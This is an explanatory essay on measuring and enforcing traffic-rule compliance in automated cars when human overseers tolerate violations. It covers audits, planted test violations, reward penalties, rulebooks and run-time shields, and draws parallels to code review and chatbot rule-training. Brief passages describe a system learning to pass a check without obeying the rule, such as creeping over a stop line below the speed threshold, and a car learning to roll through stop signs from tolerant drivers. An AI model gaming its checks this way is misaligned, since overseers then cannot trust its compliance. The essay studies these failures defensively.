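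Correction with estimated weights can leave most of the bias in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines how faithfully a language model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answers. Such evaluations often keep only the problems that the model solved, but this study also had the result for all problems, which was 50.7%. Weighting the solved problems by their number of steps gave 56.4%, which closed 23% of the gap between the result for solved problems and the result for all problems. A more flexible version closed 34%.

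### Comparing strict and lenient overseers

Random assignment deals with unrecorded differences, because on average it gives every overseer the same mix of cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on random assignment in a method called contraction, which uses only known outcomes to compare a program with human judges.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear in court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 fail to appear. To compare the program with the stricter judge, researchers start with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and let the program pick ten to detain. If seven of those ten are among the 18 who failed to appear, 11 failures remain among 80 releases, which is fewer than the stricter judge's 14.

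Releasing defendants shows whether they commit misconduct, so the most lenient judge provides the most useful data. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. New York has no such judge, so they extrapolate from judges with high release rates. Their algorithm, which also removes racial disparities, had a 12.1% lower mean squared error than a conventional one.

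In driving, the counterpart is a supremely strict driver who reacts to every violation. If the strictest drivers in a fleet react to only half, a developer might extrapolate in the same way. But the share of violations that each driver reacts to isn't on record, as a judge's release rate is. The method also fails if no driver is strict at all, because there is then no trend to extrapolate.

Economists use similar comparisons, called leniency designs, to measure the effects of a decision. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) gives an example in which a coin flip assigns each patent application to a strict or a lenient examiner. If the lenient examiner grants patents 20 percentage points more often, and the firms assigned to that examiner later file 0.1 more applications on average, each additional patent led to about 0.5 more applications. This assumes that the examiner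 affects the firms only by granting or refusing the patent.

Chen and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to recover the rate of a label:

rate = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z),

where Z identifies the decision-maker and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two groups of drivers, this is the difference in confirmed violations divided by the difference in the share of approaches that somebody really judged. In the stop-sign example it is (18% − 0%) / (90% − 0%), or 20%, which is the earlier division by 0.9.

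In the bail records, D is whether the judge released the defendant. A takeover log doesn't contain D for approaches without a takeover, because a strict driver may not have taken over either because the car stopped or because the driver missed the rolling stop. The formula also requires the gap in strictness to be unrelated to hidden causes of violations. If strict drivers notice less at night and the car rolls more at night, dividing by their average attentiveness underestimates the violation rate.

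Strict drivers may also change the car's behaviour. If they choose a more cautious driving profile, the car rolls less often with them, so their takeovers are weak evidence of how often it rolls with other drivers.

Even ranking overseers by strictness can go wrong. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes three invented judges:

| Judge | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | Found liable overall |
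|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 51% |

The first judge looks the harshest overall but is by far the mildest toward careful people. Similarly, a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator when the car makes a full stop intervenes often and could be mistaken for a strict one. A developer has to separate interventions by what the driver objected to before comparing drivers.

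Having few approaches per driver adds another bias. If each driver makes only five approaches, 37% of the strict drivers will have no takeovers and will look tolerant. A developer who counts everyone with at least one takeover as strict, and then uses the same approaches to estimate the rate, gets 32% instead of 20%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a related bias in studies with many decision-makers, and avoid it by leaving out the case in question when measuring leniency. Here, the developer would judge a driver's strictness from four approaches and use the fifth for the estimate, which brings the expected result back to 20%.

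Car owners drive their own cars on their usual roads, so they can rarely be assigned at random. Random assignment would be much easier with employed test drivers, or at a software company that sends each code change to a randomly chosen reviewer.

### When only a range is left

If the assumptions for an exact answer are too strong, a developer can still work out which answers the data rule out. The lowest possible rate comes from assuming that none of the unlabelled cases is a violation, and the highest from assuming that all of them are. With random assignment, every decision-maker's range must contain the same true rate. Chen and colleagues therefore take the highest lower end and the lowest upper end:

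lower = max over z of E[DY | Z = z]

upper = min over z of E[DY + 1 − D | Z = z].

Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants, and 18% of all the judge's defendants are released and fail to appear. The true rate is 18% if the remaining 10% would all have appeared, and 28% if none of them would have. A second judge releases 85%, and 20% of all that judge's defendants are released and fail to appear, which gives a range of 20% to 35%. Combining the two ranges puts the true rate between 20% and 28%.

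Takeovers give a much wider range than bail decisions, which reveal both good and bad outcomes, because drivers don't confirm when the car stops properly. In the stop-sign example, the strict drivers confirm violations in 18% of approaches and leave the other 82% unlabeled, so the violation rate could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. Data from the tolerant drivers doesn't narrow this range. If no drivers are strict, the range is 0% to 100%.

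Even so, a developer who considers 10% unacceptable can act on the 18% without knowing how many violations the strict drivers missed. Outside knowledge can narrow the range considerably. For example, if an audit shows that strict drivers catch 60% to 95% of rolling stops, the range shrinks to 19% to 30%.

Working with ranges can also produce better programs. Chen and colleagues took data on 10,459 home loans, simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on a factor missing from the learning programs' data. Weighting did about as well as ignoring the problem. A program trained to limit its worst-case error over the possible range did better. It even beat a program based on the covariance formula when that formula's assumptions held. The researchers suspect this is because the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate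 reliably.

A new version of a system leaves more outcomes unknown. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lending company that knew how approved borrowers had repaid, but not what would have happened to applicants whom its staff refused and a new program would accept. If such applicants make up 10% of the total and both kinds of error are equally costly, the difference in error between staff and program can only be narrowed to a range 20 percentage points wide. The same problem arises when a driving update rolls through junctions where the old version stopped, because no driver has yet had a chance to object.

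*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomly giving some decision-makers the program's recommendations while leaving the final decision to them. The trial then provides outcomes from decisions made with and without the recommendations. D'Amour explains that combining these outcomes can narrow the range further than relying only on those from the more permissive way of deciding.

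### Filling in labels where experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues try to cover the cases that weighting can't correct for. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. Where it gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, they treat the experts' implied judgement as the true label. They then use weighting for the remaining cases.

They tested this on records from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county only learns whether a child had to leave home if it investigates. In the real data, filling in labels hardly changed overall performance, probably because the model could confidently predict few of the decisions not to investigate. It helped considerably in a partly artificial version of the data, but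 the researchers had constructed those labels so that the workers' confident dismissals were always right.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extend the method to records where only one expert handled each case. With such records, a confident prediction might reflect the habits of a single busy worker. They therefore calculate how much the prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and rely on the prediction only if it doesn't depend mainly on a small group of experts. The extended method was significantly better at identifying children whom workers considered at high risk for reasons that don't necessarily lead to removal from home.

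In that setting, agreement plausibly reflects expertise. It may also reflect expertise when experienced drivers all let a car edge over a solid line to leave room for a fallen cyclist. Filling in "acceptable" would then teach the car a sensible exception that a literal reading of the rule leaves out.

In the stop-sign example, drivers take over at 9% of rolling stops, which is above the 5% threshold. If only 5% of approaches had a strict driver, the figure would be 4.5%, and the method would entrench the error by labeling the 1,910 uninterrupted rolling stops as acceptable. The check for a dominant expert would not prevent this, because it guards against one person's quirks and most of the fleet would share this habit.

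De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. They recommend using knowledge of the field to decide whether to trust the agreement. For traffic, that knowledge includes the law, and a developer who consults the law doesn't need the drivers' agreement to label a rolling stop.

### The same arithmetic with other drivers

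Suppose the random 10% of approaches have drivers who prefer violations. These drivers take over at 90% of full stops, and no one else takes over. The car stops fully on 800 of their 1,000 approaches, so they take over 720 times, or on 72% of approaches. Dividing 72% by 0.9 gives a fault rate of 80%.

This estimate is as sound as the 20% from the strict drivers. It correctly gives the share of all approaches that these drivers would object to, including those they never supervised. Weighting could correct for the roads they chose, and an audit could check how reliably they react, but neither would make their objections to a full stop legally correct. The developer prefers the strict drivers' answer because the law requires a full stop, which the developer knows from a source other than the takeovers.

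## Which added checks reveal the violations that overseers let pass?

Reviewers or software can check recordings against the written rule, even where no driver took over. In the earlier example of 10,000 approaches to stop signs, drivers did not take over on 9,820, and the car rolled through the stop sign on 1,820 of those.

### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose the developer draws 400 of the 9,820 uninterrupted approaches at random, and reviewers with the written rule in front of them decide whether the car stopped. They should find about 74 rolling stops, or 18.5%. The margin of error is

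1.96 × √(0.185 × 0.815 / 400) = 0.038,

so about 95% of such audits would come within 3.8 percentage points of the true rate. Applied to all 9,820 approaches, 18.5% gives about 1,820 rolling stops. With the 180 that drivers flagged, the total is 2,000, or 20% of all approaches. The audit would work just as well in a fleet without a single strict driver, where the statistical corrections gave no estimate at all.

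Reviewers can also measure how often strict drivers react to rolling stops, which the earlier estimate had to assume. Those drivers left 820 approaches uninterrupted. A random sample of 400 from the whole fleet would include only about 33 of them, so reviewing all 820 is better. The reviewers would find 20 rolling stops, which means the strict drivers caught 180 out of 200, or 90%.

Pinterest has run audits like this every day for over a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of views goes to posts that break a given policy. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. They argue against relying on reports partly because some users don't report content they were looking for, much as a driver who likes to speed doesn't flag speeding.

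### Finding rare, severe violations

Suppose a pedestrian was stepping off the kerb during 20 of the 1,820 rolling stops. A random sample of 400 would contain 0.8 of these cases on average, and 44% of samples would contain none.

The developer can look harder where such cases are likely. Say the car's cameras detected a pedestrian on 500 of the approaches, which include 16 of the 20 cases. Reviewers then watch 200 approaches from each group:

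| Group | Approaches | Chance of review | Severe cases found, on average | Weight of each case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected | 500 | 40% | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| No pedestrian detected | 9,320 | 2.1% | 0.09 | 46.6 |

The weight is again 1 divided by the chance of review. On average, the weighted total is 16 + 4 = 20, which is correct. Reviewers find about eight times as many severe cases as before, so engineers have far more examples. The estimate of the total improves less, with its standard error falling from about 22 cases to 14, because a single find in the second group adds 46.6 to the total. Skipping that group would make the result look more stable, but its four cases would have no chance of being found.

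Dobi and colleagues use a finer version of the same idea. Each post's chance of review is proportional to

w = C × (s + ε),

where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from another model, and ε is a small constant that keeps every post's chance above zero. The score only decides what to review and never counts as a label. For the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, a worse risk score widened the margin of error by up to 63% but left the estimate essentially unbiased. Relying too heavily on the score also backfired. When they raised it to the fourth power, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

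### Letting software apply the rule

Software can check all 9,820 approaches if the rule depends only on things the car records, but somebody still has to define a stop. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) counts an automated car as stopped if it spends at least half a second at no more than 0.5 m/s, or about 1 mph. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022) requires two seconds at a standstill. A car that stands still for one second passes the first test but fails the second, so the threshold should come from the traffic code rather than from what is easy to compute.

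A threshold alone cannot check a rule about the order of events. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) writes rules for merging traffic in a logic that can express "before" and "until". Software then turns each rule into a monitor that steps through a recording. A monitor for stop signs would start in the state "approaching" and switch to "has stopped" when the car comes to rest. If the car crossed the line before that switch, the monitor would report a violation.

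Added checks catch faults that common driving scores hide. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the share of rolling stops separately because a rolling stop can score better on distance from a human driver's path than a proper stop that comes slightly late.

A check can also be wrong. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) automatically labels each moment of simulated traffic, with labels that include running a red light and driving the wrong way. It also marks a stop as abnormal if no vehicle blocks the road, no light is red and no sharp turn lies ahead. This rule has no exception for stop signs, so it would apparently mark a lawful stop at one as abnormal when the street is empty.

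The most obvious objection to automatic checks is that their sign or map data may be wrong. In road tests for *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), a BMW displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph area. A checker using the same reading would not flag the car for driving at 50 mph. Basulto-Elias, Hallmark and colleagues avoided this problem in *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* (2023) by confirming the stop signs by hand. Because drivers pass the same signs repeatedly, checking about 180 junctions covered 2,596 approaches. People can also do this task reliably. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two raters judging whether an image showed a stop sign reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

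Checking a junction once doesn't help with temporary signs, such as the stop sign in a school crossing guard's hand that the BMW also failed to recognise. Reviewers watching a random sample of video could still catch violations of these signs. Simulators avoid the problem because their software records where every sign is. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) provides automatic checks for 34 kinds of sign, in scenes where obeying the sign takes a deliberate decision. It can reveal a system's tendency to break a rule before any driver has a chance to tolerate it, but it can't measure how often the system does so on real roads.

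For code, the security scanner that Baumann and colleagues ran on each commit does the same job. Scanning matters more as people write less of the code themselves. In 41% of the study's cases, agents wrote over 99% of the committed code. Tests are another automatic check, provided that the assistant can't edit them. A company can keep a protected copy of the tests outside the project and run it after every change.

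*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a flaw that users would easily miss. A function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but ChatGPT's code just checked whether the path started with that name, so a folder called "safedir2" would also pass. A protected test that requests a file from "safedir2" would expose the flaw. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code from agents, but only 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing it.

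### Was it legal, was it safe, and would you want it?

A reviewer who gives a drive a single mark has to weigh the law against safety and taste, and the developer can't see how. Three separate questions keep them apart. A typical reviewer might answer as follows:

| What the car did | Legal? | Safe? | Would you want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled through a stop sign on an empty street | No | Probably | Yes |
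| Made a full stop there with an impatient driver behind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crossed a solid line to leave room for a fallen cyclist | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

Waymo's raters judge legality separately, but the result goes into a combined score. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that each possible path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor efficiency. A path whose only fault is one legal violation gets 8. A lawful path that brakes needlessly and wastes time also gets 8, unless the rater deducts more for the combination. Both scores are well above 6, the minimum for a path that counts as safe and feasible. The combined score summarizes driving quality reasonably well, but a developer looking for tolerated violations needs the legality judgment by itself.

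Developers can also train on separate judgements of preference and rule-breaking, as DeepMind did with its chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had people do two tasks: choose the reply they preferred, and judge whether the chatbot had broken a specific rule. Some rules covered faults that raters might otherwise let pass, such as the chatbot claiming to have a body. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement. People preferred the resulting chatbot to the baselines, and when they tried to make it break a specific rule, it did so in only 8% of conversations.

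Separate questions don't fully solve the problem of reviewers who share the drivers' norms. One Tesla user told Nordhoff and De Winter that "almost everyone does rolling stops", and a reviewer who agrees may answer "legal" without much thought. *Judging facts, judging norms* measured a related effect with invented rules, including a dress code and a policy on dogs in flats. Some participants saw the rule and said whether a picture or comment broke it. Others only said which features were present, such as a large dog, and software applied the rule to their answers. On average, the first group found fewer violations, by under 8 percentage points for two of the rules and between 15 and 20 for the other two.

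A developer can therefore also ask for plain facts, such as whether the wheels stopped turning before the line. The study recommends training on the first group's answers if a system is supposed to judge as people do, which makes sense for justified exceptions like the one for the fallen cyclist. Asking both questions shows where reviewers make exceptions, and someone who knows the law can then look at those cases.

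Agreement between reviewers depends heavily on the task. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, experts used a 10-point scale to rate videos of drivers taking back control, and their average kappa was only 0.44. In *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, two observers used a fixed list of errors and violations and reached 0.70 to 0.87.

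Noticing an event can be harder than classifying it. In *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During “Blue-light” Driving*, three raters marked critical situations in emergency driving. Only 54% of the situations were marked by all three, partly because the raters split long incidents differently, but they mostly agreed on the type of those situations (kappa 0.79). Reviewers will probably do better judging a short clip of one stop-line crossing than watching a whole drive and reporting anything illegal. Even then, they may agree only because they share the drivers' norms.

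### Asking drivers for their reasons

Only the driver knows why they took over. Since a software update in late April 2026, Tesla has required drivers to give a reason each time they take over from Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. They can choose Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or record a voice note.

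None of the prompt's four options mentions a broken rule. A driver who brakes because the car is rolling through a stop sign and one who accelerates because it is stopping fully could both choose Preference. Adding the options "it broke a rule" and "it was too cautious" would separate them. Electrek reports that some drivers tap anything to clear the screen, and that the prompt can distract people just when they need to watch the road. Letting drivers dismiss the prompt would produce fewer answers but probably more honest ones.

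Software can try to infer why a driver took over, but it may discard the most useful cases. *DRARL* (2025) looks for nearby road users whose movements explain a takeover. If it finds none, it treats the takeover as casual and discards it. It would probably discard a takeover by a strict driver who objected to a rolling stop on an empty street.

Developers could also ask drivers about violations they didn't stop. After the car has parked, it could show the driver a short clip of a rolling stop where they didn't take over and ask whether they noticed it at the time and whether they minded. The answers would help distinguish drivers who tolerated the violation from those who were distracted, though some people won't remember or won't admit that they were looking at their phone.

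### Testing reviewers with planted violations

Reviewers also miss violations. A developer can measure how many by mixing recordings of known violations into the ones they review. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Screeners caught 88% of these images at the airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

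Suppose the reviewers in the stop-sign audit catch 80 of 100 planted rolling stops and never flag a full stop. They would then flag about 59 of the 400 sampled approaches instead of 74. Dividing by 0.8 brings the estimate back to 18.5%, with a wider margin of about 4.7 points because the 80% is also an estimate. If reviewers sometimes flag lawful behaviour, the correction becomes

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f),

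where r is the share of violations they catch and f is the share of lawful cases they flag by mistake. Dobi and colleagues use this formula and warn that f matters most for rare violations. If one approach in 1,000 is a violation and reviewers wrongly flag one lawful approach in 1,000, about half of all flags are wrong. The planted recordings should therefore include lawful lookalikes.

Planted cases have to look real. Screeners who examined 600 of the airport images judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on top of a purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Reviewers of edited driving videos could likewise learn to spot the edits.

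Real violations avoid that problem, but the recorded ones are those somebody already noticed. For example, McAleese and colleagues found that bugs contractors deliberately inserted into code were harder to spot and more severe than the ones reviewers had found earlier. A catch rate measured on either set could be wrong for violations nobody has found yet.

Planting violations also changes how well people search. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which people watched road videos lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard. They missed even the most dangerous hazards about twice as often when 4% of the videos contained a hazard as when 50% did. Reviewers who rarely see a severe violation will probably miss more of them, too.

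Adding known targets can counteract this. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students found more rare letters on a screen when the experimenters added 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials. When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter was among the known targets. Planted rolling stops may therefore help reviewers find rolling stops without helping them notice illegal turns.

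### Cost, privacy and learning to pass the check

Watching 400 half-minute clips takes a little over three hours. Code is much slower to review. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, so 400 examples would take over 300 hours. Pinterest cut its cost per label by about 95% by having a language model do most of the labelling, and people check a random subsample. AI reviewers can also find more faults than people do. McAleese and colleagues' models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though they also reported some bugs that didn't exist.

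Pinterest reduces the privacy risk by working with posts and view counts instead of user identities, restricting access and limiting how long it keeps the data. Driving recordings are more sensitive, since they can reveal where someone lives. An automatic stop-line check needs little more than the car's speed and its distance from the line, so the developer can delete the rest. Reviewers need video, but usually not the date, the address or the view inside the car.

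If a developer builds a check into the reward, the system can learn to pass it without following the rule. A car rewarded for half a second below 0.5 m/s could creep over the line at 0.4 m/s without stopping. Glaese and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem by collecting new ratings on each improved version of Sparrow, including from people who were trying to make it break a rule. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors for bugs that their AI critic sometimes missed, and twice gave the contractors an updated critic.

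Pinterest uses the labels from its audits only for measurement and never to remove posts. A car developer could likewise keep the random audit out of training. If the automatic check found rolling stops on 2% of approaches and reviewers found them on 12%, the developer would know that the check was missing violations. The audit becomes a less independent test if engineers keep adjusting the car until the audit results look good.

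## Should rules be enforced separately from what the overseer wants?

An audit can show that a car rolls through a fifth of all stop signs and that its drivers are happy to let it. The developer then has to decide whether to train the habit away, knowing that some customers will like the car less. Training it away requires a training signal about the rule itself, which few systems seem to have. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most driving systems trained with reinforcement learning lack an explicit rule-checking layer, so nobody can be sure their manoeuvres are legal.

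### A penalty for each violation

The simplest option is to subtract a fixed penalty κ whenever a check finds a violation. The framework of Pronovost and colleagues leaves room for extra reward terms like this. At a stop sign, the reward for action a becomes

R(a) = −φ(a) − κ · v(a),

where v(a) is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

With the violation-preferring driver from the earlier stop-sign example, a full stop scores −0.30 on average and a rolling stop scores −0.02 − κ, where κ is the penalty for rolling, so the full stop scores higher once κ exceeds 0.28. With tolerant drivers, the two are tied without a penalty, and any positive penalty favors the full stop. For the mixed fleet that learned to roll, with 5% strict and 25% violation-preferring drivers, the penalty must exceed 0.025 to favor the full stop.

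These thresholds assume that ω, the weight on staying close to the prior policy, is almost zero. Otherwise the penalty also has to overcome habit. If the prior rolls 8.5 times as often as it stops, full stops become more common than rolling ones only when

κ > 0.28 + ω · ln 8.5.

At ω = 0.1 this comes to 0.49, and getting the car to stop fully 99% of the time requires a penalty of about 0.95. Errors in the check raise the threshold further. If the check catches 80% of rolling stops and wrongly flags 5% of full ones, the penalty has only 75% of its intended effect, and the original threshold of 0.28 rises to 0.37.

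Real drivers may be at least this impatient. The Porsche commuters chose a higher speed on 34.2% of straight stretches. If none of them minded the car going faster, a penalty for speeding would have to exceed 0.34 per stretch.

Enough impatience from drivers can outweigh a penalty for rolling. If drivers began to take over at 60% of full stops, a penalty of 0.5 would no longer be enough, and the car would go back to rolling.

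### A cap on violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets an acceptable level of violations and training finds the price. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, J_C(π) is its expected total cost (here, violations, with later ones counting for less), and d is the cap. A common way to solve this is to look for

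max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)].

The multiplier λ serves the same purpose as κ. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, which tends to rise while the car exceeds the cap on violations and fall when it doesn't. With a cap of one violation per hundred stop signs and ω = 0.1, λ would settle near 0.95 in the example. If drivers started taking over at 60% of full stops, λ would rise to about 1.25 and the car would keep stopping.

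The cap applies to the average, so a car could stop at 99 quiet junctions, roll through the one beside a school, and still meet it. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant in which the multiplier λ depends on the situation, so the penalty can be higher near the school. If the check wrongly flags some full stops, the car can't meet a cap of zero even by stopping every time. λ then keeps rising until the policy avoids stop signs even when that prevents the car from reaching its destination.

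### Ranked rules

Both methods add up rewards and penalties, so they don't say which rule should give way when two conflict. A rulebook does. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rule as a function r that measures how badly a planned path breaks it, starting from zero, and a rulebook as a set of rules with an order of priority. Path x is at least as good as path y if

for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

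A path may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that two rules can also be equally important, or impossible to compare.

Consider a delivery van that blocks a lane beside a solid line:

| Path | Missing safety clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
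| Wait behind the van | 0 m | 0 m | 10 minutes |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.5 m | 0 m | None |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 0.8 m | None |

If keeping clearance ranks above staying inside the line, and staying inside the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits for as long as the van stays. If a cyclist falls in front of the car, too close for it to stop, the car crosses the line under the same ranking. So a strict ranking handles conflicts between safety and law well, but it doesn't allow the car to cross the line even slightly to avoid a delay, however long. The developer could change the order for particular situations. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

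Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, turned a ranking of priorities into weights. Their planner multiplies each squared violation by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. The weights only bias the planner toward the intended order. A large enough gain on a lower priority can still outweigh a violation of a higher one, which could eventually get the car past the van.

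In 150 recorded traffic scenes, this planner complied with safety and traffic rules about as often as the human drivers had, at 93.6% against 93.7%. When all the rules were weighted equally, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million widened it to 1.03 points, so the ranking of the rules mattered more than the size of the penalties. But the planner squares violations, so exceeding the speed limit by a tenth as much brings only a hundredth of the penalty, and it kept to the limit 2.3 points less often than the humans did. It also records how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer can check this later.

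### Blocking an action at run time

A shield checks each action just before the car carries it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the shield can reject an unsafe action, remove it from a list of options, or replace it with a permitted one. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, the replacement is the permitted action closest to what the policy wanted:

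a* = argmin ½|a − μ(s)|² subject to g(s)ᵀa + c ≤ d.

Here μ(s) is the policy's choice, c is the cost so far, and g(s) estimates how much the action adds to it. If a car is doing 49 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and the policy chooses to gain 3 km/h over the next second, the shield would limit the gain to 1 km/h.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a design that falls back on adaptive cruise control when no permitted action remains. Production cars also combine learned driving with conventional software. NVIDIA says its system in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety stack alongside the AI that does the core driving, but it is describing safety and does not mention rolling stops.

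A shield that overrides rule-breaking actions can enforce a full stop however impatient the driver is, but not at a stop sign that the cameras missed. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that works without retraining the policy. This is convenient, but a policy that tends to roll through stop signs will still tend to do so if the shield fails. Worse, drivers who dislike the enforced full stops will press the accelerator, and the policy may learn from those takeovers in the next round of training. A developer who uses a shield should therefore keep them out of the training data.

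### What compliance has cost so far

Recent experiments suggest that explicit rule training works, but with drawbacks that depend heavily on the test. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the UK Highway Code into automatic checks for speed, following distance and giving way. The model's action earned +1 for each applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for each it didn't. The training score was the average of these values, plus a small bonus for rules satisfied, minus the squared distance from an expert's action.

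The model trained only by imitation passed 92.9% of checks, and training on the rules raised this to 97.6%. The imitation-only model never slowed down when it had to give way, and it passed only 43.6% of speed checks on icy roads, where the demonstrations sometimes broke the rule. The best version trained on the rules passed every check of both kinds, but it braked in 38.7% of its decisions on straight roads, compared with about 30% for two other versions trained on the same rules. Dagda and colleagues used the same checks for training and testing, and the model only predicted actions for recorded simulator images, so the results show that it learned the checks but don't yet show that it drives lawfully.

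*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, reports a clearer tradeoff. Adding a reward term for red lights cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six scores on the nuPlan driving benchmark fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan scores progress and comfort, among other things, but not stopping at red lights. A team that wanted the best score would drop the term, and the main version of *DriveZero* doesn't have it. The violation rate also allows some rule-breaking, since it counts only scenes where the human driver in the recording obeyed the light.

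In *TrafficSignBench*, obeying signs was associated with fewer collisions. The benchmark compares two ways to make a planner obey signs. One is to retrain it on successful drives that followed the rules. The other is to leave the planner unchanged and impose hard limits near signs, such as requiring the car to brake before a stop line.

| Planner | Obeys the sign and arrives | Arrives | Collides | Efficiency score |
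|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT-2, a planner trained by imitation | 5.9% | 56.1% | 43.3% | 208 |
| PlanT-2, retrained | 72.3% | 74.8% | 12.0% | 100 |
| PlanT-2 with hard limits | 67.3% | 70.7% | 28.5% | 156 |
| CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 73.7% | 21.0% | 149 |
| CaRL with hard limits | 80.0% | 81.3% | 13.0% | 122 |

The efficiency score fell in every case, but more cars arrived. Some of the improvement comes from explicit access to the rules, which the original planners lacked. When the experimenters hid the signs' identity from the retrained planner, its success rate on a sample of scenes dropped from 72.8% to 15.4%. The retrained planner also received the signs as data, so it never had to read one. The experiments didn't simulate a driver who could get impatient, so the results don't measure how many people would switch such a car off.

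### The case for letting some violations pass

An automated car that never broke a traffic rule would sometimes drive badly. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Gerdes and Thornton discussed an obstruction beside a double yellow line and argued that a car could weigh many traffic laws against other goals, with firmer limits on collisions. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether automated cars should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians.

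Speed limits are the hardest case for strict enforcement, because a car that holds to 65 mph while everyone else does 75 forces others to brake or overtake. Following rules rigidly can also confuse other road users. *ScenicRules* points out that hesitation at a busy junction leaves them unsure what the car will do. Nordhoff and De Winter describe the rolling stop as "an illegal yet accepted human behavior", so a driver behind a car that stops fully may not expect it. But much of this is an argument against hesitating, since a car can stop completely, move off promptly and be easier to predict than one that creeps.

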